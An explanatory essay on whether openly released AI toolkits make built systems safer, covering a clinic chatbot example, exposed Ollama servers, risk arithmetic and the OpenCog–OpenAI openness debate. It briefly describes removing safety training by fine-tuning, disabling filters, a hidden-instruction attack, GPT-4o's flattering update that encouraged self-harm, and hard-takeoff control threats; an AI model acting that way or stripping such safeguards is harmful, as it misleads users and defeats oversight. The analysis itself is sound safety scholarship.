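# Does open release of AI development toolkits make the systems built with them safer or riskier?

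## What AI toolkits contain and what "safer" means

An AI development toolkit, or kit, is a set of reusable parts for building AI systems: trained models, code for training and adapting them, software that connects them to other programs, tools for catching bad behaviour, and documentation. A releaser is the person or organisation that publishes a kit. A builder is anyone who uses a kit to make or set up a system, from an expert team to a hobbyist. Releasers choose how much control to keep. With a hosted kit, the model runs on a company's servers, and the company can monitor, restrict or end its use. With open release, anyone can download the parts, run them and change them without asking permission each time.

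People have long argued over whether open release makes the finished systems safer. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 letter, signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) also favour open AI in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, but write that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones because testing and monitoring need steady funding, which volunteer projects rarely have. These views could both be right, since openness might help the field as a whole even if the models people can download today are less well protected.

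### The parts of a kit

A small clinic might want a chatbot to question patients before an appointment and answer their questions afterwards. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* describes a similar prototype that takes patients' histories before they see a physician. It is written in Python and uses Qwen3-14B, a model anyone can download.

The clinic starts with a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts so that the model turns an input into a useful output. An open-weight model is one whose weights are public, whether or not its training data and code are. Downloading the weights spares the clinic the cost of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, and lets it keep patients' records on its own machines. But running a model locally can take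 real expertise and computing power, whereas companies design hosted models to be easy to use, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out. A programmer can work out what source code does by reading it, but someone who has only the weights has the finished product without the blueprint, as Tan and colleagues put it, and must judge the model by trying it out.

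Training code and recipes let the clinic fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples such as the clinic's own after-care leaflets. Google's open-weight medical model, MedGemma, is an obvious candidate. Google lists patient interviewing and triage among its possible uses and tells developers to validate their adapted version before putting it into service. Google also says the model "isn't yet clinical-grade" for reading medical images. In *High-dimensional medical imaging*, Google DeepMind warns against letting the outputs directly inform diagnosis or treatment. According to Hugging Face's *MedGemma 1.5 model card*, the model has not been evaluated or optimised for multi-turn use, meaning conversations with more than one exchange, which is how people would use it in a clinic's chat window.

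An agent framework is software that lets a language model use tools, keep memory and act on a computer or online service. With one, the chatbot can book appointments and look things up in a patient's file. It can also cancel the wrong appointment or read out the wrong file, where a plain chatbot could only have written a bad sentence. (OpenClaw is a framework of this kind in the hands of non-experts.)

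Toolkits also include safety tools: test suites, monitors, and filters such as Llama Guard, a model that checks another model's inputs and outputs. François and colleagues surveyed the open ones and found that content filters mostly cover text chat in English, and that few tools exist for monitoring a system once people are using it. A clinic with many Portuguese-speaking patients therefore gets less protection than it may expect. A filter built to catch hate speech and self-harm also can't detect that an answer is out of date because the clinic changed its advice on wound dressings last month.

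No download provides everything the clinic needs. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* says that an institution deploying a chatbot needs, among other things, human review and triggers for handing a patient over to staff, and both require someone on duty to respond. This is why François and colleagues hold that nobody can vouch for an AI system's safety without knowing its intended use. The same weights might be fine for summarising letters but dangerous for triage.

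### Mistakes, attacks and bad intentions

A well-meaning builder can make a mistake. If the clinic fine-tunes on outdated leaflets, the chatbot might tell a patient with a fever after surgery to wait until Monday. An outsider can also attack a system that otherwise works as planned, perhaps by sending a message with hidden instructions, and steal other patients' conversations. Or the builder can intend harm from the start, like a fraudster who downloads the same weights and makes a bot that poses as the clinic to collect insurance numbers.

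These need different remedies. Clear documentation and careful defaults (the settings a kit uses when the builder chooses nothing) help the clinic a good deal but do nothing to stop the fraudster. Safety training, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, could hinder the fraudster, but anyone who holds the weights can try to remove it with further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to do so, but raises concern about the determined few. The word "safer" is also awkward here, because a kit that makes systems more reliable does the same for the fraudster's system.

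François and colleagues argue that the debate over openness has focused on malicious builders and users and neglected well-intentioned developers, whose errors they count among the causes of many present harms. Some co-authors are from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which have a stake in open models, so this emphasis is convenient for some of them. The criticism still seems fair, because a clinic is a much more typical builder than a fraudster, and we can learn little about one from an argument about the other.

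Attackers often get in through a mistake. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, by default accepts connections only from the same computer. Many builders open it to the whole internet by changing one setting.

### Safer than what?

"Safer" needs a comparison, and the clinic has at least three available.

The clinic could use a hosted kit. The company that hosts it then watches for misuse and can repair a fault for every customer at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded, and this open-weight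 model is downloaded more than three million times a month. But with a hosted kit, the clinic has to send patients' words to the company, and the company can change the model while the clinic is relying on it.

*Promising performance of locally deployed large language models* (Lanter, Masel and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial models with two locally hosted ones on twenty questions of the kind patients ask after orthopaedic surgery. Four reviewers graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The local models did well enough that a hospital might consider using them. But twenty questions is a small test, and comparing answers doesn't cover most of the mistakes a clinic can make in setting up the system around the model.

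Building the model itself from scratch is hardly an option. Developers might instead write their own software around an existing model, or use a scripted questionnaire with no language model, which was the baseline in the history-taking study. Home-made code avoids the defects of a popular toolkit but has its own, which nobody else will look at.

The clinic could also build nothing, but some risk would remain. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that patients already ask general-purpose chatbots about contraception and pregnancy symptoms.

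Someone considering an open release faces the comparison on a larger scale. The question is usually framed as one of marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts the idea but warns that total risk can climb even if every release passes this test, because each may be slightly riskier than what came before.

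### Three assumptions

Arguments on both sides lean on premises about the builders and the public, often without stating them.

The skill assumption is that people who can build a system with a kit also understand enough to make it safe. It was more plausible when building was hard, because the difficulty kept out many people who didn't know what they were doing. The best evidence for it would be a random sample of finished systems in which beginners' errors were about as rare as experts'. Evidence against it would be many live systems with faults that a competent administrator avoids.

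LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports a scan that found 12,269 Ollama servers open to the internet with no login. Users had been asking for a built-in login since 2023. In September 2024, Ollama's founder turned down working code for one and suggested that builders put a separate proxy server in front, which assumes they have the skill to do so. The scan can't show what share of builders leave their servers unprotected, because it misses servers behind a proxy. It therefore doesn't support LeakIX's conclusion that nobody follows the founder's advice.

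The built-in safety assumption is that safety put into a kit survives in systems made by people who do not understand it. One could test this by having beginners adapt a kit in ordinary ways and examining the resulting systems. The evidence on safety training is discouraging, since studies that Casper and colleagues review show that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it. They add that anyone running an open-weight model can easily switch off an external filter. Safe defaults look more promising. Redis, a database program, used to accept connections from anywhere without a password, and attackers compromised thousands of installations. Since 2016 it has refused outside connections unless the builder explicitly allows them, which protects even builders who have never heard of the problem. LeakIX uses this example to criticize Ollama. The example would be much stronger evidence with counts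 of exposed Redis servers before and after the change, which are missing.

The review assumption is that public inspection finds and fixes faults faster than attackers or careless builders spread the harm. Experience with ordinary software offers reasonable support for this. François and colleagues cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which describes a general consensus among security specialists that open security tools help defenders more than attackers. We could settle the matter for AI kits if we knew when each fault entered the code, when someone found it, when a fix came out, when builders installed it, and when the first attack happened.

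Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, traced 890 known vulnerabilities in the outside packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects. The median vulnerability stayed undisclosed for 56.2 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. Of the projects that listed their packages in a file, 75.8% listed at least one vulnerable version. Only 17.3% of the projects had any recorded update to a clean version, though half of those updates came within 11 days of the clean version becoming available. Attackers may have been just as slow to find the vulnerabilities, but the delays suggest that code anyone can inspect may still go uninspected for years, and model weights are harder to inspect than code.

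### One system and all systems

Even with good evidence on all of this, two people could agree about how safe each system is and still disagree about whether the release makes things safer, because one may mean per-system risk and the other total risk. Per-system risk is the chance that one built system is unsafe. Total risk is the expected harm from all the systems that get built. An invented example shows how much the two can differ.

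Suppose that without a kit, only ten expert teams can build a certain kind of system, and each has a 2% chance of producing an unsafe one. The expected number of unsafe systems is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. Then someone releases a well-made kit. A thousand builders use it, including the ten expert teams, and the risk per system falls to 0.5%. Each system is now a quarter as likely to be unsafe, but the expected number of unsafe systems rises to 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, twenty-five times as many.

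The chance of at least one unsafe system takes one more step. If each system is unsafe with probability p, it is safe with probability 1 − p. If the failures are independent, so that one builder's error tells you nothing about another's, then all n systems are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one unsafe system is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the experts that is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. For the kit users it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

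The kit in this example could attract up to 40 builders before the expected number of unsafe systems exceeded the old figure of 0.2. Cutting the risk per system by a factor of four therefore reduces the expected number of unsafe systems only if the number of builders grows less than fourfold. This calculation treats all unsafe systems as equally bad, which is a large simplification. A thousand hobby chatbots with ten users each may do less damage than one faulty system in a national health service, so a proper estimate would multiply each system's risk by the harm it could do.

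### When everyone shares the same defect

That formula assumes independence, which is doubtful for toolkits because people who use the same kit share its faults. The opposite extreme is a hypothetical case where kit users never make mistakes of their own, but there is a 0.5% chance that the kit contains a defect that makes every system built with it unsafe.

| Invented case | Builders | Risk per system | Expected unsafe systems | Chance of at least one |
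|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, separate mistakes | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Kit users, separate mistakes | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 99% |
| Kit users, one shared defect | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 0.5% |

The expected number of failures is still 5, since averages don't depend on independence. But there is now a 199 in 200 chance that nothing fails and a 1 in 200 chance that all thousand systems fail together. With real kits, failures are neither fully independent nor fully shared. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that one vulnerable package can put thousands of projects that depend on it at risk.

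Ollama had a defect of this sort in 2026. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions before 0.17.1 accepted a malformed model file and read past the end of the memory set aside for it. An attacker could then extract data stored there, possibly including passwords for other services and the conversations of people using the server at the time. If the clinic ran its chatbot this way, those users would be its patients. Cyera, the security firm that found the flaw, estimated in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that about 300,000 servers were reachable from the internet.

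Cyera also says that Ollama listens to the whole network by default. NIST and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study based on 293 days of internet scans, say that it listens only locally until builders open it up. If they are right, the leak required both a shared defect and a builder's decision to change the setting, and strangers on the internet could not reach the machines of builders who left it alone. SentinelLABS counted 175,108 distinct exposed machines over the period, many of them seen only once, and found the same compressed model format on 48% of them. A flaw in how that format works could affect a large share of the exposed machines at once.

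A defect in a shared toolkit can be fixed once for everyone, while teams that built their own systems would each have to make their own repair. But the fix only reaches those who install it. Of the 12,269 open servers in the LeakIX scan, roughly 1,000, or about 8%, were still running versions with a serious flaw from 2024 that let anyone take them over. Hosted toolkits have shared defects as well. GPT-4o's flattery reached its users through a single update, which OpenAI then withdrew centrally.

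### What the kit replaces

So far the invented example has assumed that the 990 new builders would have built nothing without the kit. Suppose instead that 300 of them would have gone ahead with worse parts, at a risk of 3% each. Without the kit, the expected number of unsafe systems is then 9.2, with 9 from these builders and 0.2 from the experts. With the kit it is still 5, so the release that looked harmful now cuts the total nearly in half. At the same 3% risk, the two totals would be equal if 160 of the new builders would have gone ahead without the kit.

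An assessment of safety should also count benefits. Counting only unsafe systems leaves out the good done by a chatbot that catches a dangerous symptom on a Saturday night. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions other benefits that depend on open weights, such as adapting a model to a minority language that no large company serves. But builders may not be able to obtain these benefits. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) imagine an organisation that releases a model for a minority dialect, with everything public and a generous licence, to a community that gains little because it lacks the money or the training to adapt it.

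The result in the example depended on how many builders would otherwise have made something worse, and that number is usually missing for real releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open model with the tools people already have, and reports that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

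## OpenCog and the early dispute over open-source general AI

People argued about open release long before there were capable models to download. In January 2008 a few programmers published OpenCog, a free toolkit for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. If it had worked, anyone with a good enough computer could have had one.

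OpenCog's main designer, Ben Goertzel, had been working on a similar system at the company Novamente. In posts on Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source software, developers describe a handful of people hurriedly tidying code for Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open projects. The toolkit had a shared store of knowledge, the AtomSpace, and modules for reasoning with probabilities, evolving small programs and directing attention. By 2012 the team was using it to run characters in a virtual world, with goals such as keeping up their energy and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) acknowledge in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that these goals weren't chosen with friendliness to humans in mind.

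The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that worried about AI destroying humanity, helped found OpenCog. By 2012, according to Goertzel and Pitt, the institute preferred closed development. Both sides of the dispute thought AGI was coming and might be catastrophic, but they disagreed about whether publishing the code would help.

### Arguments for building in the open

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Open Source AI* (2008), starts from the danger of corruption:

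1. Whoever designs and pays for a superhuman AI will in effect be deciding for everyone.
2. People who decide for others are tempted to serve themselves, and here the temptation would be intense.
3. Preventing corruption requires transparency.
4. So the design should be open source.

The premises are about the insiders, whom Hibbard assumes to be corruptible. The premises support letting outsiders read the design, but it's less clear that they support letting them run it, which an open-source licence also allows.

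His other main argument starts from his doubt that anyone can prove an AI will stay friendly as it develops. He concludes that the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Goertzel and Pitt agree, and cite the programmers' saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This is the review assumption, and it requires people who can spot a flaw in an AGI's design, want to spend their time looking, and finish before somebody switches the AGI on.

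Hibbard considers the objection that open code might help "malicious and incompetent people" build harmful AIs. He answers that benign and competent people should build powerful AIs first, and that their AIs can then restrain the others. This depends on progress being slow enough for democratic governments to react, and on those governments winning the race to build AI. The public has since spent years talking to chatbots, roughly as he predicted, but this doesn't show how fast the later stages will go. His answer also offers no help to incompetent people, who need it more than they need an opponent.

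Hibbard cites his experience with Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions that he released as open source in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it came true, and its users were generous and helpful. He rightly calls this evidence anecdotal, but its bigger weakness as a guide to AI is that a bad data visualization harms hardly anyone.

Goertzel and Pitt are more tentative and describe their preference for openness as an intuition. They distrust any elite that claims to know what is best for everyone. They also argue that secrecy offers poor protection, because outsiders can seize a closed project by force, its leaders can go bad, and a member can defect with the code. In response to the worry that terrorists might adapt an open AGI, they note that dangerous technical knowledge is already public and that terrorist groups make little use of it. They suggest that most people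 who join such groups cannot turn public knowledge into working machines, but admit that nobody knows how much protection this provides.

Most of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals for making AGI friendlier would work equally well in a secret laboratory. These include giving the system several ways of learning ethics, teaching it in stages, keeping its goals stable and making it consult people before it rewrites itself. Three others depend more on openness. One is to connect AGI closely to the internet, where a wide range of people could teach it and make their values known. Another is to build online tools that help people with opposed views reach agreement, so that the AGI's goals reflect more than its programmers' opinions. The third is to create a community of AGIs, perhaps running on volunteers' computers, that have similar ethics and correct any member that goes wrong. Goertzel and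 Pitt concede that such a community couldn't stop a member that suddenly became far more powerful than the rest.

An open licence also lets a builder remove the precautions. Goertzel and Pitt come close to this objection when they imagine two teams working from separate copies of the same codebase. One team is building an "AGI Nanny" that would hold back dangerous technology until humanity was ready, while the other is rushing to launch a self-improving AI. They mention this possibility only in passing, but it threatens most of their other proposals, because the second team could take everything useful from the first and leave out whatever slowed it down.

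### The hastiest builder

In December 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI and told the journalist Steven Levy that its work would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that many AIs, used by many people, would restrain the occasional bad actor.

Scott Alexander, writing on his blog, thought they were worrying about the wrong doctor. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. The argument goes roughly like this:

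1. It is quicker to build a powerful AI without testing its behaviour than with testing.
2. At least one capable developer will skip the tests.
3. If careful developers publish their work, careless ones can start from the same point.
4. The first superhuman AI will be hard to control, and nobody will have time to correct it.
5. So open release lets the most careless developer decide when everyone faces the danger.

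Dr. Amoral doesn't have to be malicious, and he certainly isn't incompetent. He can build the system and doesn't care enough about checking it.

Steps 2 and 3 require very little from the builders. People who can inspect source code can also launch it, and it takes only one of them to launch it too early. Supporters of open source sometimes answer that people can "fork" a bad project, meaning copy its code and develop a better version. Forking works well for people who are stuck with bad software, but it helps much less when the software is running on someone else's machine and can hurt them from there.

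Alexander's argument depends mostly on step 4, and he is open about this. If AI improves gradually and people can control it, he thinks openness makes sense because it stops one owner from gaining too much power. His case against openness applies if AI goes through a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time. However, he deals rather quickly with the worry about concentrated power. He trusts governments to break up or regulate an AI company that becomes too powerful, but Hibbard's first argument is about what happens when the people in charge can't be trusted.

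The post soon reached OpenAI's founders. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces a thread from court records in which Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk the link on 2 January 2016 and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, wrote to Musk that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup."

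Few people could be the dangerous builder Sutskever describes, who is unscrupulous and has a great deal of hardware. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) describes a scenario in which a very large number of people, none of them necessarily unscrupulous, become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She thinks this is particularly likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, if individuals' computing power grows quickly while unsafe AGI needs only a simple extension of known methods, and if organisations can't keep software secret for long. She also considers a variant in which safe AGI comes first but can't defend people against the unsafe systems that follow.

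Her last condition helps both sides. If software leaks anyway, secrecy provides less safety than its defenders hope, and deliberate release adds less danger. The condition about computing power looks doubtful for training leading models. But Sutskever and Bergal were writing about software, and someone who downloads trained weights doesn't have to do the training.

### Goertzel's reply

In March 2016 Goertzel answered critics of a petition for transparent AGI in *Transparent AGI*, a post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. He grants that any particular AGI might be safer if a well-chosen group controlled it. But he thinks the critics overlook that openness affects what kind of AGI gets built as well as who gets it. He expects a large and varied community with no product to sell to build a more robust and beneficial system than a company would.

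He then divides the danger by who holds the AGI: a malevolent group, a group with broadly good aims, or a group with narrow aims such as profit or national security. Openness probably makes trouble from the malevolent group more likely. If openness also produces better systems, it makes accidents less likely for the other two groups. Goertzel thinks this could outweigh the added danger from the malevolent group.

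Goertzel accepts that if AGI depends on one simple trick, there is a reasonable argument for a trustworthy group keeping it secret. He expects AGI to be a complicated assembly of many components, in which case outsiders would have more to contribute and there would be no single secret to protect. He doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument, and he bases his central premise, that open projects produce safer AGI, on his own feeling and on the quality of big open-source projects such as Linux.

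Even if he's right about that, the number of builders still matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that each capable team has a 5% chance of launching an AGI without adequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one team does so is about 14% with three teams and about 64% with twenty. To bring the risk from twenty teams back down to 14%, openness would have to cut each team's chance from 5% to about 0.8%. Goertzel gives reasons to expect an improvement, but no way to judge whether it would be sixfold.

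### Bostrom takes openness apart

Both sides had mostly treated openness as one thing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers separately the effects of developers disclosing their science and source code, data, safety techniques, knowledge of what AI can do, and goals. He expects almost any of these to do good in the near term, mainly by spreading useful technology. He has doubts about openness when someone is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

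Sharing code and science at that stage shrinks the leader's margin. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay near the front. The leader then risks losing its position if it pauses. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a two-year lead could do that work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would have to skip it or let a less careful rival go ahead. A close race also rules out safety measures that reduce performance. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of the others can choose it.

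Openness also changes who can compete. In a note, Bostrom gives a simple model in which building an AI takes *k* key ideas and a lone researcher has probability *p* of finding each one in the time available, so the chance of finding them all is *pᵏ*. A larger team has a higher probability *q* of finding each idea, which makes it (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to succeed. If *p* is 10%, a team of ten has a *q* of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The team is then about 11,700 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher if both must find all five ideas, but only about 6.5 times as likely if four of the five are already public. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but the same effect applies to any good toolkit. Working alone matters less when the kit already contains more of the work.

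He is sceptical of Altman's hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. Open development makes shared code more likely, and AIs made from the same code might all have the same flaw in their controls, in which case the twenty teams might fail together.

The benefits of openness for safety come mostly from letting outsiders in. Researchers elsewhere may be less prone to a project's groupthink and more interested in safety for its own sake. And if developers believe they will share in the benefits of AI whoever builds it first, they have less reason to cut corners in order to win. Bostrom's verdicts on the different forms of openness vary accordingly:

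| What a developer shares | Main long-term effects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | A closer race, with less room for caution | Harmful for control of AI if the race is near its end |
| Data | Much as for code, with added privacy concerns | Depends on how widely useful the data is |
| Safety techniques | More developers able to control their systems | Good, if it reveals little else |
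| Capabilities and forecasts | Better public preparation, perhaps a fiercer race | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | More trust, and support for projects with widely shared aims | Generally good |

Safety techniques are safer to share than code. Code helps a rival catch up, which takes away time the leading developer needed to be careful, while a safety method makes the rival less dangerous and leaves the lead about the same. The condition that sharing should reveal little else is hard to meet, however. A method for making an AI follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, so publishing the method may speed up the race a little too.

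In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) proposes that developers publish the code that defines an AGI's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check the goals without being able to run the system. The idea is attractive for an AI whose goals someone has written in readable code. It would reveal much less about today's language models, because their behavior depends on trained weights, which are hard to infer from the code that defines the training objective.

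### Knowing how to build and knowing how to make safe

Knowing how to build an AGI is plausibly linked to knowing how to make it safe. Anyone who assembled one from scratch in 2008 would have spent years watching its parts fail, and would have learned something about how the whole might go wrong. But the link is weak, as Bostrom points out, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system works and much less on whether it is safe, so it is presumably easier to fool oneself about safety. Developers can see when a program fails to plan a route, but a program that plans routes well and would do something terrible in an untested situation looks like a success until that situation arises.

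Knowledge also isn't enough without the will to use it, since Dr. Amoral understands AI as well as Dr. Good does. The relevant knowledge may not even have existed for AGI. Goertzel and Pitt, who were trying to build one, thought nobody could guarantee it would be friendly.

A toolkit weakens the link further, because it can supply the ability to build without the understanding. For example, a thousand people might want to build an ordinary AI system, with their skill spread evenly from 0 to 100. If, without a toolkit, getting the system to work takes a skill of 90 and making it safe takes 95, a hundred people can build it and fifty of them can build it safely. If a toolkit lowers the skill needed for a working system to 40 but leaves the skill needed for safety at 95, 600 people can build it and 550 of them can't make it safe.

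A better kit might have safe defaults that lower the skill needed for safety to 50. Then 500 of the 600 builders can build safely, and the share who can't falls from half to a sixth. The risk per system drops a lot, but the number of people building unsafely rises from 50 to 100. The result depends on whether a kit makes safety easier by as much as it makes building easier. OpenCog was far from doing this in 2012, when its work on friendliness was still mostly a list of proposals. People have left thousands of Ollama servers open to the internet, which suggests that the gap persists in far more ordinary software, since users can get a model running there without understanding who else can reach it.

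The same reasoning undermines Goertzel and Pitt's reassurance about terrorists, which relied on the difficulty of turning public knowledge into a working system. Toolkits are meant to remove that difficulty. Goertzel and Pitt may have been right about OpenCog, which was hard to use, but their argument gets weaker as toolkits become easier to use.

People in this dispute rarely discussed well-meaning people who don't know what they are doing. The opponents of openness mainly feared careless or unscrupulous experts, while Goertzel and Pitt were reassured because the malicious people they imagined weren't experts. Hibbard mentions incompetence but treats it as one more opponent to beat. Leaving out well-meaning novices made some sense when it seemed that only a few brilliant teams could build an AGI, but it makes much less sense for toolkits that a clinic can install in an afternoon.

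### What became of OpenCog and OpenAI

OpenCog never produced an AGI, so we can't learn from its history whether releasing one would have been safe. Its original code repository is now marked obsolete. In 2021 or earlier, developers moved the parts they still maintained into separate repositories, and in what remains, some tests fail and some of the code won't compile. Thousands of people could have repaired it, but evidently few wanted to. This is only weak evidence against the assumption that outsiders will review open code, because people had less reason to inspect code that its developers were leaving behind.

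Goertzel's group started again with Hyperon, which *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes as mostly a rewrite from the ground up. Robotics and Automation News reported the release of an early version at the Web Summit in Lisbon. Goertzel mentions in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that by 2026 his team was also developing OmegaClaw, an agent framework.

OpenAI did become less open, as Sutskever's email had proposed. Musk sued, and Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that the organisation had turned into a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing the email and Musk's "Yup" as evidence that he had never understood its mission to include open-sourcing AGI. That may be true, but only weeks before that exchange Altman had told the public that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Bostrom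 had recognised that a developer can start open and close later, so its early openness does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

OpenAI's move away from openness is poor evidence that closed development is safer, because the company had several reasons for it. By its own account, OpenAI had realised in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, which is hard to raise for something you give away. Even the email that argued for secrecy on safety grounds recommended sharing everything in the short term to help recruitment.

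## Safety tools given to developers: who uses them well

People arguing about OpenCog had to imagine who would build with an open kit. Researchers have since watched developers use tools meant to make systems safer, first in ordinary software security and later in AI. These studies bear fairly directly on the skill assumption, because most participants could already build a working system.

### Lessons from encryption

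Encryption is the best-tested parallel, and experts largely agree on which encryption code is secure. Developers usually encrypt data by calling a library, a package of ready-made code. Some libraries leave them to choose the cipher, key length and several other settings. If a developer chooses badly, the program can run normally even though its encryption is easy to break, so nothing alerts the developer to the mistake.

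Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, tested whether simpler libraries lead to safer code. They sent more than 52,000 invitations to people who had contributed to Python projects on GitHub, and offered no payment. Of the 256 who finished with valid answers, 97% had been programming for more than two years and 77% earned at least part of their living from it, but 76% had no background in security. The researchers asked them to imagine writing an app for volunteers in dangerous places who gather evidence of things like human trafficking. Each person got one of five libraries, mostly at random, and used it to create and store keys, encrypt text and, in some cases, check the certificate that proves a server's identity.

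The table compares the other libraries with PyCrypto, the most popular one, on the simpler tasks, which use a single secret key. It gives odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, if half of PyCrypto users' working solutions were secure, multiplying the odds by 19 would raise the secure share to 95%.

| Library | Design and documentation | Odds of working code | Odds that working code is secure |
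|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | Many choices, few examples | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | Many choices, no examples | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| cryptography.io | Few choices for simple tasks, good examples | 1.7 | 19 |
| Keyczar | Few choices, poor documentation | 0.10 | 25 |
| PyNaCl | Few choices, detailed documentation | 1.6 | 11 |

Chance could explain the 1.6, the 1.7 and the 2.2. The other differences are too large for that.

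Simple interfaces greatly improved security, mainly by removing choices that developers could get wrong. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them mentioned blog posts or forum answers that contained insecure code. PyNaCl users couldn't make this mistake because the library picks the cipher.

This protection applied only to tasks the simple interface covered. In cryptography.io, tasks using a pair of keys required a lower-level interface with many more choices, and there the library's advantage over PyCrypto fell from about 19 times the odds to about 1.5 times. Checking certificates was the hardest task, and most libraries gave little help with it. Only 22% of attempts worked, and none of those were secure.

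Documentation mattered most for producing a working solution. Keyczar users produced only 23 working solutions, but 18 of them were secure, the best rate in the study. Keyczar users also had less than half the odds of reaching the final survey that PyCrypto users had, and one participant commented in large letters, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." At work, many of these people would have switched to another library, so Keyczar's security rate overstates how much protection it would provide. Participants who pasted in code had about three times the odds of a working solution, so the examples in a library's documentation become a kind of default, whether or not its makers intended that.

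Surprisingly, neither years of Python experience nor familiarity with the library helped predict whether working code was secure. A security background raised the odds of secure code by a factor of about 1.6, but the plausible range is 0.94 to 2.6, so it may have made no difference. The paper's introduction describes this effect more confidently than the data support. The sample included hardly any beginners, so the study can't show how much worse they would do. The results do weaken the skill assumption for ordinary professionals, who often wrote code that worked but wasn't secure.

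Afterwards, participants reviewed their own code and said whether they thought it was secure. In 78 of 396 tasks, about 20%, they thought insecure code was secure, so they saw no reason to ask for help. Neither the choice of library nor a security background clearly changed this rate. The participants were volunteers who knew that the imaginary users' safety was at stake, so hurried developers at work might well do worse.

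It matters that the participants wrote code. In a later experiment, Fulton, Lewis and colleagues had Python programmers do encryption tasks by writing code from scratch, looking for problems in existing code or fixing it. The writing tasks revealed more about the security problems with libraries and their documentation than the other two did. This is hard to square with the assumption that reviewers will find a kit's flaws, since it suggests they can miss a design flaw that leads developers to make mistakes.

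### When the right setting depends on the case

Developers using AI safety tools often have to supply some of the judgement themselves, because what counts as fair, suspicious or harmful depends on what the system is for. The makers of an encryption library, by contrast, can choose a strong cipher for every user.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied tools that show which facts about a person most influenced a model's prediction. They observed eleven data scientists at a large technology company, with an average of two years in their roles, as they examined a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, so the model treated 38-year-olds as unusually likely to be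 high earners.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Only four of the eleven noticed the odd ages. One participant saw the spike at 38, admitted not knowing the reason, and decided it made sense. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

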